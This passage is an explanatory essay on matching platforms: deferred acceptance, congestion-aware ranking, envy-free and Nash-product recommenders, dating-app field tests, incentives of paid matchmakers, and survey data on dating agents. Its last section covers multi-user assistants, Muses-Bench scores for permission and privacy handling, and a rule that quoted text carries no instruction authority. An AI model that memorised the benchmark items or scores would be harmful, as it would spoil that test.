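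Accounting for both people's preferences makes a large difference to the number of matches. In a simulation with about 8,000 men and 5,000 women, ranking women only by how likely each man was to like them produced 0.040 matches per man. Multiplying that likelihood by how likely each woman was to like him, and ranking by the result, produced 0.123, although women received fewer likes.

### When every list has the same person at the top

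Suppose a platform shows each of three seekers one candidate. Each seeker likes candidate 1 with probability 0.9 and candidates 2 and 3 with probability 0.6 each. The candidates accept anyone, so the chance that both people say yes equals the seeker's chance of liking the candidate. Candidate 1 therefore ranks first for all three seekers, even though each candidate can meet only one person.

If the platform sends all three seekers to candidate 1, a meeting takes place unless all of them dislike her, so the expected number of meetings is $1 - 0.1^3 = 0.999$. If it sends one seeker to each candidate, the expected number is $0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.1$. The first seeker sent to candidate 1 adds 0.9 of a meeting, the second adds 0.09 and the third adds 0.009, while either of the last two would add 0.6 if sent to another candidate. This waste is called *congestion*. The product doesn't account for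 it because it depends only on the two people in each pair, not on who else is using the platform.

Every seeker does better when they spread out across the candidates. Each has about a 33% chance of a meeting when they all go to candidate 1, but even the less lucky ones have a 60% chance when they spread out. So most of the problem is a coordination failure. The seekers also have a small conflict of interest over who gets candidate 1, which the platform could settle by drawing lots.

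On a real platform, people see long lists and pay less attention to items further down. *Optimizing Rankings for Recommendation in Matching Markets* (Su, Bayoumi and Joachims, 2021) models this for a job site. A job seeker looks at the job in position $k$ with, for example, probability $1/k$, and applies if it appeals. Each employer then goes through its applicants, starting with the most suitable, and its attention falls off in the same way. Each stronger rival who applies makes the employer less likely to reach a given application. The paper proves that in some markets, ranking jobs only by how much they appeal to each seeker loses a number of matches that grows at least in proportion to the size of the market.

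Ranking by the product works well when tastes differ. In simulations with random preferences, it did as well as a method that chose everyone's lists together to maximize total matches. When everybody wanted the same people, it did no better than ranking by one side's wishes. Su and colleagues also tested both methods on ratings from 500 men and 500 women on the dating site Libimseti, using a model to fill in missing ratings. Ranking by the product gave 957 expected matches, and choosing the lists together gave 1,199. Nobody acted on those lists, so the gain depends on the model of attention being roughly right. The joint method also doesn't help everyone. On data from a networking service at a computer science conference, it improved the prospects of just over 88% of the 925 participants.

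### The Gale–Shapley algorithm

Crowding is also a problem for bodies that assign partners centrally, such as those that place junior doctors in hospitals. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a solution in "College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage" (1962). Everyone ranks the people on the other side, and one side proposes:

1. Each proposer without a partner asks the person highest on his list who has not yet refused him.
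2. Each receiver keeps the best offer she has had so far on hold and refuses the rest. If a better one arrives later, she drops the one she was holding.
3. Refused proposers go back to step 1. The procedure stops when every proposer either has an offer on hold or has nobody left to ask.

The offers become final only at that point, which is why the procedure is also called *deferred acceptance*. It always ends because nobody asks the same person twice.

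The result is a *stable matching*, a pairing in which no two people would both rather be with each other than with their assigned partners. Economists call two such people a *blocking pair*. To see why none can exist, suppose a man prefers another woman to his partner. He must have already asked her, and she must have refused him for someone she liked more. Receivers switch only to someone they like more, so she still prefers her partner to him.

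There can be several stable matchings, and which one results depends on who proposes. Suppose Omar likes Rosa best and Paul likes Sue best, but Rosa prefers Paul and Sue prefers Omar. If the men propose, each asks his favourite, nobody receives a rival offer, and both men get their first choice. If the women propose, both women get their first choice instead. Both matchings are stable. In general, each proposer gets the best partner he could have in any stable matching, and each receiver gets the worst partner she could have in one.

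The proof starts from the first time a woman refuses a man she could have had in some stable matching. She refuses him for a rival she prefers. No woman the rival could have in a stable matching has refused him yet, so he likes this one at least as much as any of them. In the stable matching that pairs her with the first man, she and the rival would both prefer each other to their partners, so that matching can't be stable.

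The procedure is also strategyproof for the proposers, but receivers can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. When the men propose, Rosa can falsely declare that she would rather stay single than be with Omar. Omar then asks Sue, who drops Paul, and Paul, Rosa's favourite, asks Rosa. The economist Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that no procedure can guarantee a stable matching and be strategyproof for everyone. A designer who wants stability must therefore decide which side to favour. Letting the men propose gives the women the worst of the stable outcomes, though it may seem natural on an app where men send most of the first likes.

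People in laboratory experiments often misreport their preferences even when honesty is their best strategy, because they don't realize this or don't trust the procedure. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had language models act for the participants and found that the models reported truthfully at substantially higher rates than people in comparable experiments. Formal matching procedures also generally produced more stable and efficient results than free negotiation between the agents. However, one strategyproof procedure, meaning one in which misreporting never helps, did not always get more honest reports than a modified version of deferred acceptance that is not strategyproof.

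### When the stable pairing is not the best one

Stability and total welfare can conflict even with four people. In this table, seekers $a$ and $b$ can each meet candidate 1 or candidate 2, and both members of a pair value their meeting equally.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seeker $a$ | 10 | 8 |
| Seeker $b$ | 8 | 1 |

Seeker $a$ and candidate 1 are each other's first choice, so every stable matching pairs them. That leaves $b$ with candidate 2, and the two pairs are worth 11 in total. The other matching, $a$ with 2 and $b$ with 1, is worth 16. It is also better under the Nash product and the worst-off-first rule, because the product of the pair values is 64 instead of 10 and the lowest value is 8 instead of 1. But to reach 16, the matchmaker has to separate $a$ and 1, who would both rather be together. They lose 2 points each, while $b$ and 2 gain 7 each.

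Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Hoefer (2012) explain in *Friendship, Altruism, and Reward Sharing in Stable Matching and Contribution Games* that when both members of each pair get the same value from it, a stable matching always achieves at least half the best possible total. For any pair in the best matching, at least one member must already be in a stable pair worth at least as much, because otherwise both would do better by pairing with each other. Each stable pair has two members, so it can account for at most two pairs in the best matching. If one partner can get up to $R$ times as much from a pair as the other, the guarantee falls to $1/(1+R)$ of the best total.

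The conflict also shrinks if people care about one another. Suppose everyone is in the pairing worth 16, and $a$ and candidate 1 are thinking of leaving their partners for each other. Their partners would then end up together. If $a$ and candidate 1 each count everyone else's gains and losses at a fraction $\alpha$ of their own, switching is worth $2 + 2\alpha - 14\alpha$ to each of them. This is negative once $\alpha$ is above one sixth, so they stay if they have a modest concern for the other two.

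In a hospital match, a doctor and a hospital that prefer each other to their assigned matches can phone each other, so an unstable assignment tends not to last. An app without a search function can make an unstable assignment last by never showing $a$ and candidate 1 to each other, so that neither knows the other is available. If both are principals, the matchmaker is helping two other users by withholding the introduction that $a$ and candidate 1 would each most want. That is hard to defend unless members have agreed to a service that works this way.

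### What current algorithms aim at

One recent target keeps the count of expected matches but puts each user's own list first. Tomita (2026), in *MODE*, writes the number of matches that user $i$ can expect in a form equivalent to

$$U_i = \sum_j v_{ij}\,p_{ij}\,q_{ji}\,s_{ji}$$

The new terms are $v_{ij}$, the chance that $i$ looks at $j$'s profile, and $s_{ji}$, the chance that $j$ reaches $i$'s application. The value of $v_{ij}$ depends on $j$'s position in $i$'s own list, which Tomita calls the *direct effect*. The value of $s_{ji}$ depends on how many stronger rivals also apply to $j$, and therefore on everyone else's lists, which is the *indirect effect*. The sum of $U_i$ over all users is the expected number of matches on the whole platform.

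MODE starts from any set of lists and calculates $s_{ji}$ for every pair. To do this quickly, it goes down each employer's order of preference and works out how likely each applicant is to push the next one down a place. It then gives every user the list that would be best for them if nobody else's list changed, and repeats the process. If the lists stop changing, no user could do better with a different one, so the result is a Nash equilibrium. Sometimes the lists cycle instead, and MODE returns the set it has tried with the most expected matches.

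For the three seekers, spreading out is an equilibrium of this kind. A seeker sent to candidate 2 has a 0.6 chance of a meeting. If she were sent to candidate 1 instead, she would compete with the seeker already there. If candidate 1 chooses at random when both like her, the newcomer's chance is $0.9 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5) = 0.495$, so she is better off with candidate 2. Sending everyone to candidate 1 is not an equilibrium, since any of them would do better elsewhere.

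In simulations based on about 1,000 users of each gender from a dating platform, MODE gave over 10% more expected matches than ranking by the product or any other method that could handle that many people. With 200 of each gender, it gave slightly fewer than slower methods that directly maximize the total. In a simulated job market with 100 employers and 150 job seekers, MODE took a few seconds, while those methods took more than ten hours. About a tenth of users in the simulated markets could have had a better list, but would have gained very little from it.

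Tomita argues that direct effects matter more because people see their own list and can tell when it's bad. That is a good reason to expect fewer complaints but a weaker one to think users are better off, because someone who loses a job to a rival the system sent to the same employer has lost just as much without seeing why. The equilibrium also covers only applicants, and employers' interests enter only through the number of matches.

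A system can also aim to be fair in how often it shows people to others. In *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (Tomita and Yokoyama, 2026), one user *envies* another on the same side if taking the other's places in everyone's lists would give them more expected matches. A set of lists is *envy-free* if nobody envies anybody. When the system shows candidate 1 to all three seekers, candidate 2 has no chance of a meeting, but in candidate 1's place she would have a chance of $1 - 0.4^3$, or about 0.94. When the system shows each candidate to a different seeker, no candidate would gain by swapping places.

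Completely random lists are envy-free too, but they waste many good introductions. Tomita and Yokoyama instead maximize the Nash product of expected matches on each side:

$$\prod_{i} U_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \prod_{j} V_j$$

Here $U_i$ is a man's expected number of matches and $V_j$ is a woman's. The algorithm adjusts the lists women see to raise the men's product, then the lists men see to raise the women's, and repeats. In each product, a small gain counts ten times as much for someone with 0.2 expected matches as for someone with 2. If users look only at the top name on their list, lists that maximize both products are exactly envy-free. With longer lists, they are nearly envy-free if each user has enough others with similar prospects.

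In a simulated market of 75 people on one side and 50 on the other, when tastes were entirely individual, fairness reduced expected matches only slightly, from 136.4 under the method that maximizes the total to 136.0. The reduction was larger when people largely agreed on who was attractive. The total-maximizing method then gave 90.5 matches, with about 1,729 cases of one person envying another on the larger side, out of 5,550 possible. Maximizing the Nash product gave 79.6 matches and about 2 cases of envy. With preferences estimated from 200 men and 200 women on a Japanese dating platform, maximizing the Nash product reduced the cases of envy from 765 to 45 and the expected matches from 111 to 90.

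A platform can also compromise between the product and the total. Tomita and Yokoyama do this with rules that rank outcomes in the same order as power means, with an exponent $\alpha$ between 0 (the product) and 1 (the total). On the same dating data, with a faster approximate method, moving from the product to $\alpha = 0.2$ raised expected matches from 79 to 86, while cases of envy rose only from 61 to 74.

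Sekiya and colleagues instead change what counts as a match. On CoupLink, two people who like each other can exchange messages, but a woman with ten matches in a day is unlikely to get to know all ten men. The researchers therefore assume that she picks one at random to pursue, and they call that one an *effective date*. If $\mu_j$ is the number of matches that woman $j$ can expect in a day, the chance that she and man $i$ have an effective date is approximately

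$$\delta^*_{ij} = \frac{1-e^{-\mu_j}}{\mu_j}\,\delta_{ij}$$

The fraction is the average chance that she picks him when the number of her other matches varies randomly around $\mu_j$. It is about 0.95 if she expects 0.1 matches and 0.20 if she expects five. Her effective dates, summed over all the men, total $1 - e^{-\mu_j}$, which never exceeds one, much as candidate 1 could never provide more than one meeting.

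To raise the number of effective dates, the researchers capped each woman's expected matches. Their algorithm goes through the pairs from the highest score down, and shows the woman to the man if he has space in his list and she is still under her cap. Because each score applies equally to both people, this gives the same result as deferred acceptance with the same caps. In the table of four people, with room for one partner each, the algorithm would also make the same choice, matching $a$ with candidate 1 first and ending with a total of 11.

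In the simulation with 8,000 men and 5,000 women, the best cap they tried was 1.5 expected matches a day:

| | Ranking by the product | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Matches per man | 0.123 | 0.093 |
| Effective dates per man | 0.058 | 0.062 |
| Chance that a man gets any match | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| Chance that a woman gets any match | 8.6% | 9.3% |

The cap reduced matches by a quarter and raised effective dates by about 8%. Women's chances of at least one match improved, but men's fell by about a fifth, so whether the cap helps men depends on how accurate the discount for crowding is. In a smaller simulation, limiting the number of men who saw each woman to 25 reduced matches without increasing effective dates, while a limit of 40 increased effective dates by 5%. When CoupLink tried the 1.5 cap on real users in January 2026, the results were more mixed.

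### What a count of matches leaves out

These targets all treat every match as equally good. A pair who would certainly like each other a little scores higher than a pair with an even chance of falling in love. Effective dates also ignore the value of choice. A woman with five matches may find someone she likes much more than she would with only one, but the formula counts one date either way because it assumes she picks at random. Sekiya and colleagues present this assumption as a simple way to discount crowded matches, not as a description of how people choose.

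The targets also don't measure whether a relationship follows. They stop at a mutual like or an accepted application, because a platform can record these for every user. A system could in principle learn from couples who stayed together, but the platform would need data from people after they had left the app.

People whom others rarely choose can do badly under all of these methods. Showing such a person to others adds few matches, so a method that maximizes total matches may rarely do it. Someone whom almost nobody likes can be free of envy and still have hardly any matches, because they would get few even with the most popular user's places in the lists. If all of one man's chances of a match were cut to a tenth, the same lists would still maximize the men's Nash product, so he would get no extra exposure to make up for it.

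A platform can aim directly at such users. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (Ute, Ichimura and Saito, 2026) describes a system for Wantedly Visit, a Japanese job site, that aims to leave as few users as possible below a minimum number of matches. In practice, it raises the scores of users who have recently received fewer than three messages from recruiters. In a test, slightly fewer users left the site, but the difference was not statistically significant. The boost applies only where the predicted chance of a match is above a cutoff, which avoids pointless introductions but gives no help to people whose chances are poor everywhere. The minimum is meant to keep users on the site, and the test counted anyone who did not log in for four weeks as a loss, including people who had stopped looking because they had found a job.

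## What matching platforms show about brokered introductions

Companies have tried some of these methods on real users. Researchers usually measure the result in mutual likes or exchanged phone numbers.

### What people achieve without a matchmaker

A matchmaker is useful only if it improves on what people find for themselves. *Matching and Sorting in Online Dating* (Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely, 2010) estimated how much room for improvement there was on one dating site in 2003. Members searched profiles freely and emailed anyone they liked, although only subscribers could send a first email. The data covered 3,004 men and 2,783 women in Boston and San Diego over three and a half months. A match meant that both people gave contact details or wrote something like "let's meet". Men emailed about one in eight of the women whose profiles they viewed, and 4.3% of those emails led to a match.

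Hitsch and colleagues used the first emails to estimate what each person wanted in a partner, from age and income to looks and religion. They then ran the Gale–Shapley algorithm on these preferences 100 times, adding random variation for tastes that profiles don't capture, and compared the stable pairs with the real ones. The two sets were similar. The correlation between partners' ages was 0.70 in both, and the correlation for years of education was 0.12 in the real pairs and 0.15 in the stable ones. Looks were the main exception, with a correlation of 0.31 in the real pairs and 0.16 in the stable ones. Which sex proposed made almost no difference.

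On average, the algorithm gave men a partner who stood 4.6% higher in their ranking of all the women than their actual partner did, and gave women one who stood 3.8% higher in theirs. Even this small gain may not be real, because couples choose each other partly for reasons the data leave out, so the estimates undervalue actual partners. To see by how much, the researchers took pairs the algorithm had made, redrew the random part of everyone's tastes, and repeated the comparison. The algorithm then seemed to improve on its own pairs by about 8%. They concluded that a central matchmaker would have added little, though an error that large could also hide a modest real gain.

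The rankings cover only people who got at least one match, and they count only the best match for anyone who got several. The site may have served these people well and everyone else badly. *Search Frictions, Sorting, and Matching in Two-Sided Markets* also reports a different result for another dating platform, where the effort of searching made matching significantly less efficient. A matchmaker can help users more on a platform like that.

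### Choosing whom to show

Many dating apps now show each person only a few profiles a day, so the company makes much of the choice for them. Rios, Saban and Zheng (2022), in *Improving Match Rates in Dating Markets Through Assortment Optimization*, worked with an American app with about 800,000 active users, which typically showed each of them three profiles a day. The app's existing algorithm favoured profiles the viewer would like. The researchers' replacement gave more weight to whether the other person would like the viewer back, and to how often each of them logged in. It also accounted for recent matches, since each new match made a user at least 3% less likely to like another profile.

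For a week in August 2020, Houston used the new algorithm while Austin and Dallas–Fort Worth kept the old one.

| | Likes, week before | Likes, test week | Matches, week before | Matches, test week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | 11,083 | 10,091 | 704 | 890 |
| Austin | 11,440 | 11,243 | 901 | 836 |
| Dallas–Fort Worth | 15,067 | 14,796 | 1,113 | 1,168 |

Matches rose by 186 in Houston and fell by an average of 5 in the other two markets. The estimated effect is therefore 191 extra matches, or 27% of Houston's earlier total. A second experiment, with Austin as the test market, also produced a gain of at least 27%. The Houston gain occurred even though the algorithm could freely choose only 38% of the profiles there, because the app's other rules determined the rest.

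In Houston, the algorithm produced more matches even though likes fell by 9%, because it showed people fewer profiles of users who were unlikely to like them back. A company that judged the change by the number of likes would have considered it a failure.

Of Houston's 890 matches, 839 came from showing a user someone who had already liked them. Some of those likes dated from before the test, so part of the algorithm's gain may have come from using up a backlog of old likes. But matches from likes given within the same week also rose, from 267 to 436. In simulations, the algorithm sometimes delayed showing a user someone who had already liked them if the user had several recent matches. This raises the total number of matches, but two people who might have liked to meet right away have to wait without knowing it.

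Rios and colleagues counted mutual likes, not dates, and their total gives one person's tenth match as much weight as another's first. Sekiya and colleagues capped women's expected matches on CoupLink to try to spread attention more evenly. They introduced the cap in Kanto, the region around Tokyo, and compared that region with Kansai and Tokai. Over the two weeks after each recommendation, likes increased, but women's chances of a match did not measurably change and messaging declined.

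The researchers attributed this to an extreme 0.1% of cases, where each case is one woman on one day. These women had been attracting a disproportionate share of likes, but very few of those likes led to a conversation. When the researchers excluded these cases, effective dates and the chance of a match both increased under the cap. That is encouraging for the other 99.9% of cases, but the cap works by taking attention away from the most popular women, so this average leaves out the people most likely to lose by it.

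### Why a shorter list can help

*Competing by Restricting Choice* (Halaburda, Piskorski and Yıldırım, 2017) explains how limiting choice can help people even if the platform has no information about who suits whom and nobody finds long lists tiring. In its model, everyone meets $N$ candidates and can make one offer, and two people form a couple only if they choose each other. As $N$ increases, each person finds a better favourite, but that favourite also has more alternatives.

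Suppose one person's liking for another is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and so is the value a person puts on staying single. A favourite then returns an offer with probability $1/(N+1)$. Gwen values staying single at 0 and Hal values it at 0.8. The table shows how much each can expect to gain over staying single.

| Candidates each person meets | Chance that a favourite returns the offer | Gwen's gain | Hal's gain |
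|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.222 | 0.0124 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0.188 | 0.0131 |

Gwen would accept anyone, so she mainly worries about rejection and does best on an app that shows each user only one candidate. Hal wants only an exceptional partner, so he benefits from a longer list. If people like Hal leave for an app with more choice, the restricted app gets even better for Gwen, because the remaining users are more likely to accept her.

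Halaburda and colleagues use this to explain how eHarmony, which limited the profiles its members could see, could charge 25% more on average than Match.com. The price gap is consistent with the model but doesn't confirm it, because eHarmony also claimed to have a better matching algorithm. The model also doesn't justify imposing the limit on everyone, because Hal would be worse off.

A platform can also restrict who makes the first move. *Facilitating the Search for Partners on Matching Platforms* (Kanoria and Saban, 2021) models people who must spend effort to learn whether they like a candidate, and shows that when one side of the market outnumbers the other, the platform should let only the smaller side start contact. On an app with twice as many men as women, for example, women would write first. A man would then study a woman's profile only after she had shown interest, instead of studying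 dozens whose owners would never reply.

Kanoria told Columbia Business School that, surprisingly, limits on applications help most in markets with too few applicants. According to the school, both average members and the most sought-after ones stand to gain. These gains are for users in a model, who weigh costs and benefits correctly. A real member who sees three profiles a day may still feel that the app is hiding the rest.

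### Introductions that lead to jobs

LinkedIn can track more of what follows an introduction than a dating app can, because its members list their jobs. In *A causal test of the strength of weak ties*, Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2022) used experiments on LinkedIn's People You May Know feature, which recommends new contacts, to test a 1973 theory by the sociologist Mark Granovetter. He argued that acquaintances are more useful than close friends for finding work, because they hear about different openings.

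LinkedIn randomly varied how many weak and strong ties it recommended, according to Scientific American's *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job*. A tie is weak here if the two people share few contacts. The experiments involved over 20 million people across five years, during which members formed 2 billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs.

Among new contacts, moderately weak ties led to more job moves than either stronger ties or people with hardly any shared contacts. MIT News reported that the advantage of weak ties applied particularly to more digital industries. It also noted that Rajkumar works at LinkedIn.

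The result shows why it matters what a recommender optimizes for. People are probably more willing to connect with someone who knows many of their colleagues, so an algorithm that maximizes accepted invitations would tend to recommend strong ties, even where weaker ones are better for finding work.

A job move is a much more meaningful outcome than a like, but it is still only one person's outcome, and the new job may be worse than the old one. The count of job moves also leaves out effects on other people. An applicant may lose out to someone who got a tip from an acquaintance, and the acquaintance spends time answering questions and passing on tips. To learn whether the introductions made members better off as a group, LinkedIn would need to compare whole labour markets that had more weak-tie recommendations with ones that had fewer.

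### What the broker earns from a match

A dating service can lose two customers when an introduction succeeds. Gieselmann notes in *Mismatchmaker* that digital matchmakers promise to use detailed data about their users to find them suitable partners. A company that charges by the month could instead use that data to recommend people who keep a subscriber hopeful but are unlikely to become their partner.

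Whether this would pay depends on why people leave. Suppose $n$ people join each month and pay a monthly fee of $f$. Each month a member has a chance $s$ of leaving with a partner and a chance $g$ of giving up. The average member then stays for $1/(s+g)$ months, and monthly revenue settles at

$$R = \frac{n f}{s+g}$$

With a monthly fee of £30, $s = 5\%$ and $g = 20\%$, the average member stays four months and pays £120. If better introductions double $s$ and change nothing else, the average member pays £100. But if they also encourage people to keep trying, so that $g$ falls to 12%, the average member pays about £136.

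The conflict is therefore sharpest when most customers leave because they found someone, but dating apps now seem to have more trouble with people who give up. The South China Morning Post reported falling user numbers, and *AI Dating App* (Song, 2026) cites a Kinsey Institute researcher's observation that burnout from the apps has led many young adults to avoid dating. Better introductions could therefore be profitable, but so could anything else that keeps people from giving up, such as a steady supply of flattering matches that never become dates.

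A service that finds partners for its members might also attract more members or charge them more, which would raise $n$ or $f$. Success has this effect only if newcomers can tell how well the service has done for others. A couple's friends may hear how they met, but few people know what share of an app's members found no partner.

Outsiders can't easily show that a company withholds good partners, because they would have to know whom it could have recommended. The app that worked with Rios and colleagues moved towards using their algorithm in more cities after it produced more matches, which is some evidence against such withholding. However, a new match also gives users a reason to open the app again, so a company can want more matches even if it doesn't want more users to form couples.

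A company could also unintentionally work against its members. For instance, Wantedly Visit's test counted members who found a job and stopped logging in as losses. An algorithm trained to minimize such losses could learn to avoid the most successful introductions. Hitsch and colleagues, by contrast, took it as a sign that a pair might be dating when both members stopped using the dating site within two or three weeks of their match. A platform could find out which interpretation is right by asking people why they left.

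Dating companies deny that they keep people single. Hinge advertises itself as "designed to be deleted". When users sued its owner, Match Group, in 2024 over allegedly addictive features, Match replied that its business did not depend on advertising or engagement and that it tried to get people on dates and off its apps. Figures on how many members leave with a partner would be better evidence than Hinge's slogan.

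### AI matchmakers

Known, the app with the AI interviewer, charges per date instead of per month. According to Song, the AI analyses members' hesitation, intonation and laughter during the interview as well as their answers. Members then upload photos and wait. If both people agree to a paid date, the app chooses the time and restaurant and makes the booking. They can't message each other until the morning of the date.

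Under this arrangement, the company earns nothing from a member who keeps browsing, so it has a direct interest in getting people to meet. It has less interest in how the meeting goes, because ten disappointing first dates earn it more than one date that leads to marriage. Delaying messaging may spare people weeks of chat, but it also makes it harder for them to judge each other before they pay, or to arrange a date without the app.

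The interview gives the matchmaker information that a profile lacks. Members can decide what to tell the AI about a divorce, but they have much less control over what it infers when they pause. Song does not report how the app combines these signals to choose a partner.

The published evidence on outcomes is mostly individual stories. Erica Solberg, a Known member in San Diego, told reporters that she might have rejected her first match if she had been using Hinge, but found that they had a lot in common. They went on only one date. She talked with her second match for four hours and saw him again. The first date could mean that the AI noticed something Solberg would have missed, or that her usual judgement was right. Known could learn more by randomly pairing some willing members, within their stated limits, and comparing how often these pairs and the AI's pairs choose to meet again.

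### Sending an agent and hearing from one

A further step is to let an AI agent message matches on a user's behalf. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people who would use such an agent would also talk to someone else's. It analysed a survey that the dating platform Fledge.Love ran in late 2025. The survey showed 2,617 users mock-ups of such an agent, then asked how they would feel about using one and about dealing with another person's. Over 90% answered in Russian and the rest in English.

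The researchers placed users on a scale of receptivity, $\theta$, with the average user at zero and one standard deviation as the unit. The chance of giving an answer at least as favourable as a certain level is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $b$ is the receptivity at which that chance reaches one half, and $a$ is how sharply the chance rises around that point. The value of $b$ was −0.38 for at least "might try" sending an agent and 0.32 for at least "might engage" with another person's agent, so people needed to be about 0.7 standard deviations more receptive to engage with an agent than to send one. With the fitted values of $a$, a user whose receptivity is at zero on this scale has an 83% chance of being at least open to sending an agent but only a 29% chance of being at least open to engaging with one.

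The difference also appears in the raw answers. About 41% of respondents were more favourable to sending an agent than to engaging with one, while 2% were more favourable to engaging. Roughly a quarter of respondents belonged to a group in which 98% would or might send an agent but only 10% would fully engage with one that contacted them.

Leshchikova and colleagues estimated what this would mean for a platform that paired users at random. Each pair contains two *directed dyads*, one in which A's agent contacts B and one in which B's agent contacts A. If only the most favourable answers count as a yes, 38% of users would send an agent and 11.6% would engage with one, so the sender would send an agent and the recipient would engage with it in about 4.4% of directed dyads. If a "might" counts as half a yes, the figures are 50%, 25.6% and 12.8%.

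The researchers then calculated the effect of two possible rules, shown here for the stricter count.

| | Directed dyads with a sender and a willing receiver | Agent contacts that the receiver would engage with |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.4% | 11.6% |
| Only people open to receiving agents may send them | 2.0% | 11.6% |
| Agents may contact only the most receptive quarter | 3.7% | 39.4% |

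The first rule would exclude about 65% of likely senders, but it wouldn't make the remaining contacts more welcome, because it restricts who sends agents and not who receives them. The second rule more than triples the share of welcome contacts, though about six in ten would still reach someone who had not said they would fully engage. Predicting who is receptive is useful for deciding whom to ask, but it doesn't replace getting their consent.

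People who send an agent have agreed to use it and save time, but those who receive its messages have to spend time on them without having agreed to anything. Women were less receptive than men on average (8.4% would engage, compared with 13.4% of men), so men's agents would get a poorer reception from women than women's agents would from men. Sending also takes almost no effort once an agent writes the messages, which could add to the congestion that popular users already face.

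Leshchikova and colleagues recommend a setting that lets people say whether they accept messages from agents, and from whom. Given the survey answers, the sensible default is to block agents until a member allows them. AI could still play a part in other stages of an introduction. In a separate survey of 2,894 Fledge.Love users, 80% of those who gave a rating were interested in an AI-written description of how they and a match might get on. In the first survey, people were also about as open to watching two agents look for common interests as they were to sending their own agent. Many seem to object mainly to talking to a machine when they had hoped to talk to a person.

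The percentages are less certain than the direction of the gap. Users reacted to mock-ups, and those who answered may differ from those who did not. The question about sending described an agent talking while its owner was away, and the one about receiving described an agent that "responded to you", so some of the difference may come from the wording. The random-pairing calculation assumes that an agent starts the conversation, and people might feel differently about that. They may also change their minds after a few good or bad experiences with agents.

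A receiving member's choice to accept or refuse an agent also depends on disclosure. If the agent passes for its owner, the person reading its messages doesn't know there is an agent to refuse, whatever their settings.

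## Following several people's instructions and keeping their confidences

A shared assistant has to keep track of who is speaking, what each person wants, what each may decide and what each may know, all of which matter much less with a single user. Suppose Ana, who runs the schedule, wants to ship a release on Friday, and Ben, who runs security, wants to hold it back. Ben has privately told the assistant about a flaw that only the security team may know of. When Ana asks why the release is late, the assistant has to recognize that she is asking and that she wants to ship on time. It also has to know that Ben may delay a release on security grounds, and that it may tell Ana about the delay but not about the flaw.

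The weighted sum from Yang and colleagues, written out in full, has a place for each of these:

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{F}(C^{\text{share}},\,\Pi)}\ \Big[w_1U_1(a;\,C_1,\,p_1)+\dots+w_NU_N(a;\,C_N,\,p_N)\Big]$$

Here $C_i$ is user $i$'s private information, $p_i$ is that user's authority, and $C^{\text{share}}$ is the information the assistant can work with. The policy $\Pi$ states who overrides whom and who may see what, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of actions it permits. This limit is stricter than a weight. Telling Ana about the flaw is outside $\mathcal{F}$, so the assistant can't choose it, however much she would gain from knowing.

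Yang and colleagues test models on this problem with Muses-Bench, a set of simulated office situations in three parts. They fixed the weights and limits in advance. When instructions conflict, those of the higher-ranking person take priority. When someone asks for a restricted document, a list names who may see it. When the assistant arranges a meeting, everyone counts equally, and the time must suit all required attendees. A perfect score would therefore show that a model obeys a stated rule, but not that it could fairly weigh three friends' wishes about Saturday, which Yang and colleagues leave to later work.

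The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the 26 models. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had the best average.

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Privacy | Usefulness | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
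| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in July (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). Companies have since released stronger models, so the best achievable scores may already be higher.

### Choosing whose instructions to follow

In the first part, a model sees requests from two to ten people at once, along with each person's rank, and lists the requests it would accept. Its score compares that list with the correct one:

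$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{requests on both lists}}{\text{requests the model accepted} + \text{requests it should have accepted}}$$

If the model should accept four requests, and it accepts three of them plus one it should have refused, it scores $6/8$, or 75%. A separate test checks whether the model follows the requests it accepts, for example by keeping a report under 100 words.

Some models are much better at choosing which requests to accept than at carrying them out, and for others the reverse is true. The small model Qwen3-4B scored 83.8 for choosing and 57.9 for carrying out, while Grok-3-Mini scored 68.2 and 88.4. GPT-5.2 scored low for choosing largely because it accepted only 46% of the requests it should have.

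Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when people disagreed. GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, GLM-5.3 from 94.2% to 91.2%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 from 86% to 62%. The disagreement itself may not be the only cause. Yang and colleagues also gave four models the conflict cases with everyone removed except the top-ranking person. Two weaker models improved, by 6 and 11 points, but GPT-5.2 stayed about the same and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 7 points worse. Competing requests can't explain the errors of those last two models. The instructions in the conflict cases may have been harder to carry out.

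### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The prompts in Muses-Bench tell the model who outranks whom. In a real product, that ranking has to come from the model developer's general rules or from the company that sets up the assistant.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the company's ranking of instructions by source the "chain of command". Ana and Ben have the same rank in it, so the later instruction takes precedence. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* also gives no authority to quoted text. The way an application formats a group chat can therefore determine whether Ben's instructions count, regardless of his job. If the application passes on Ben's message as ordinary text with his name in front, Ben can override Ana. If it passes on the same message as a quotation inside Ana's, the model should treat Ben's words as information, not as an instruction.

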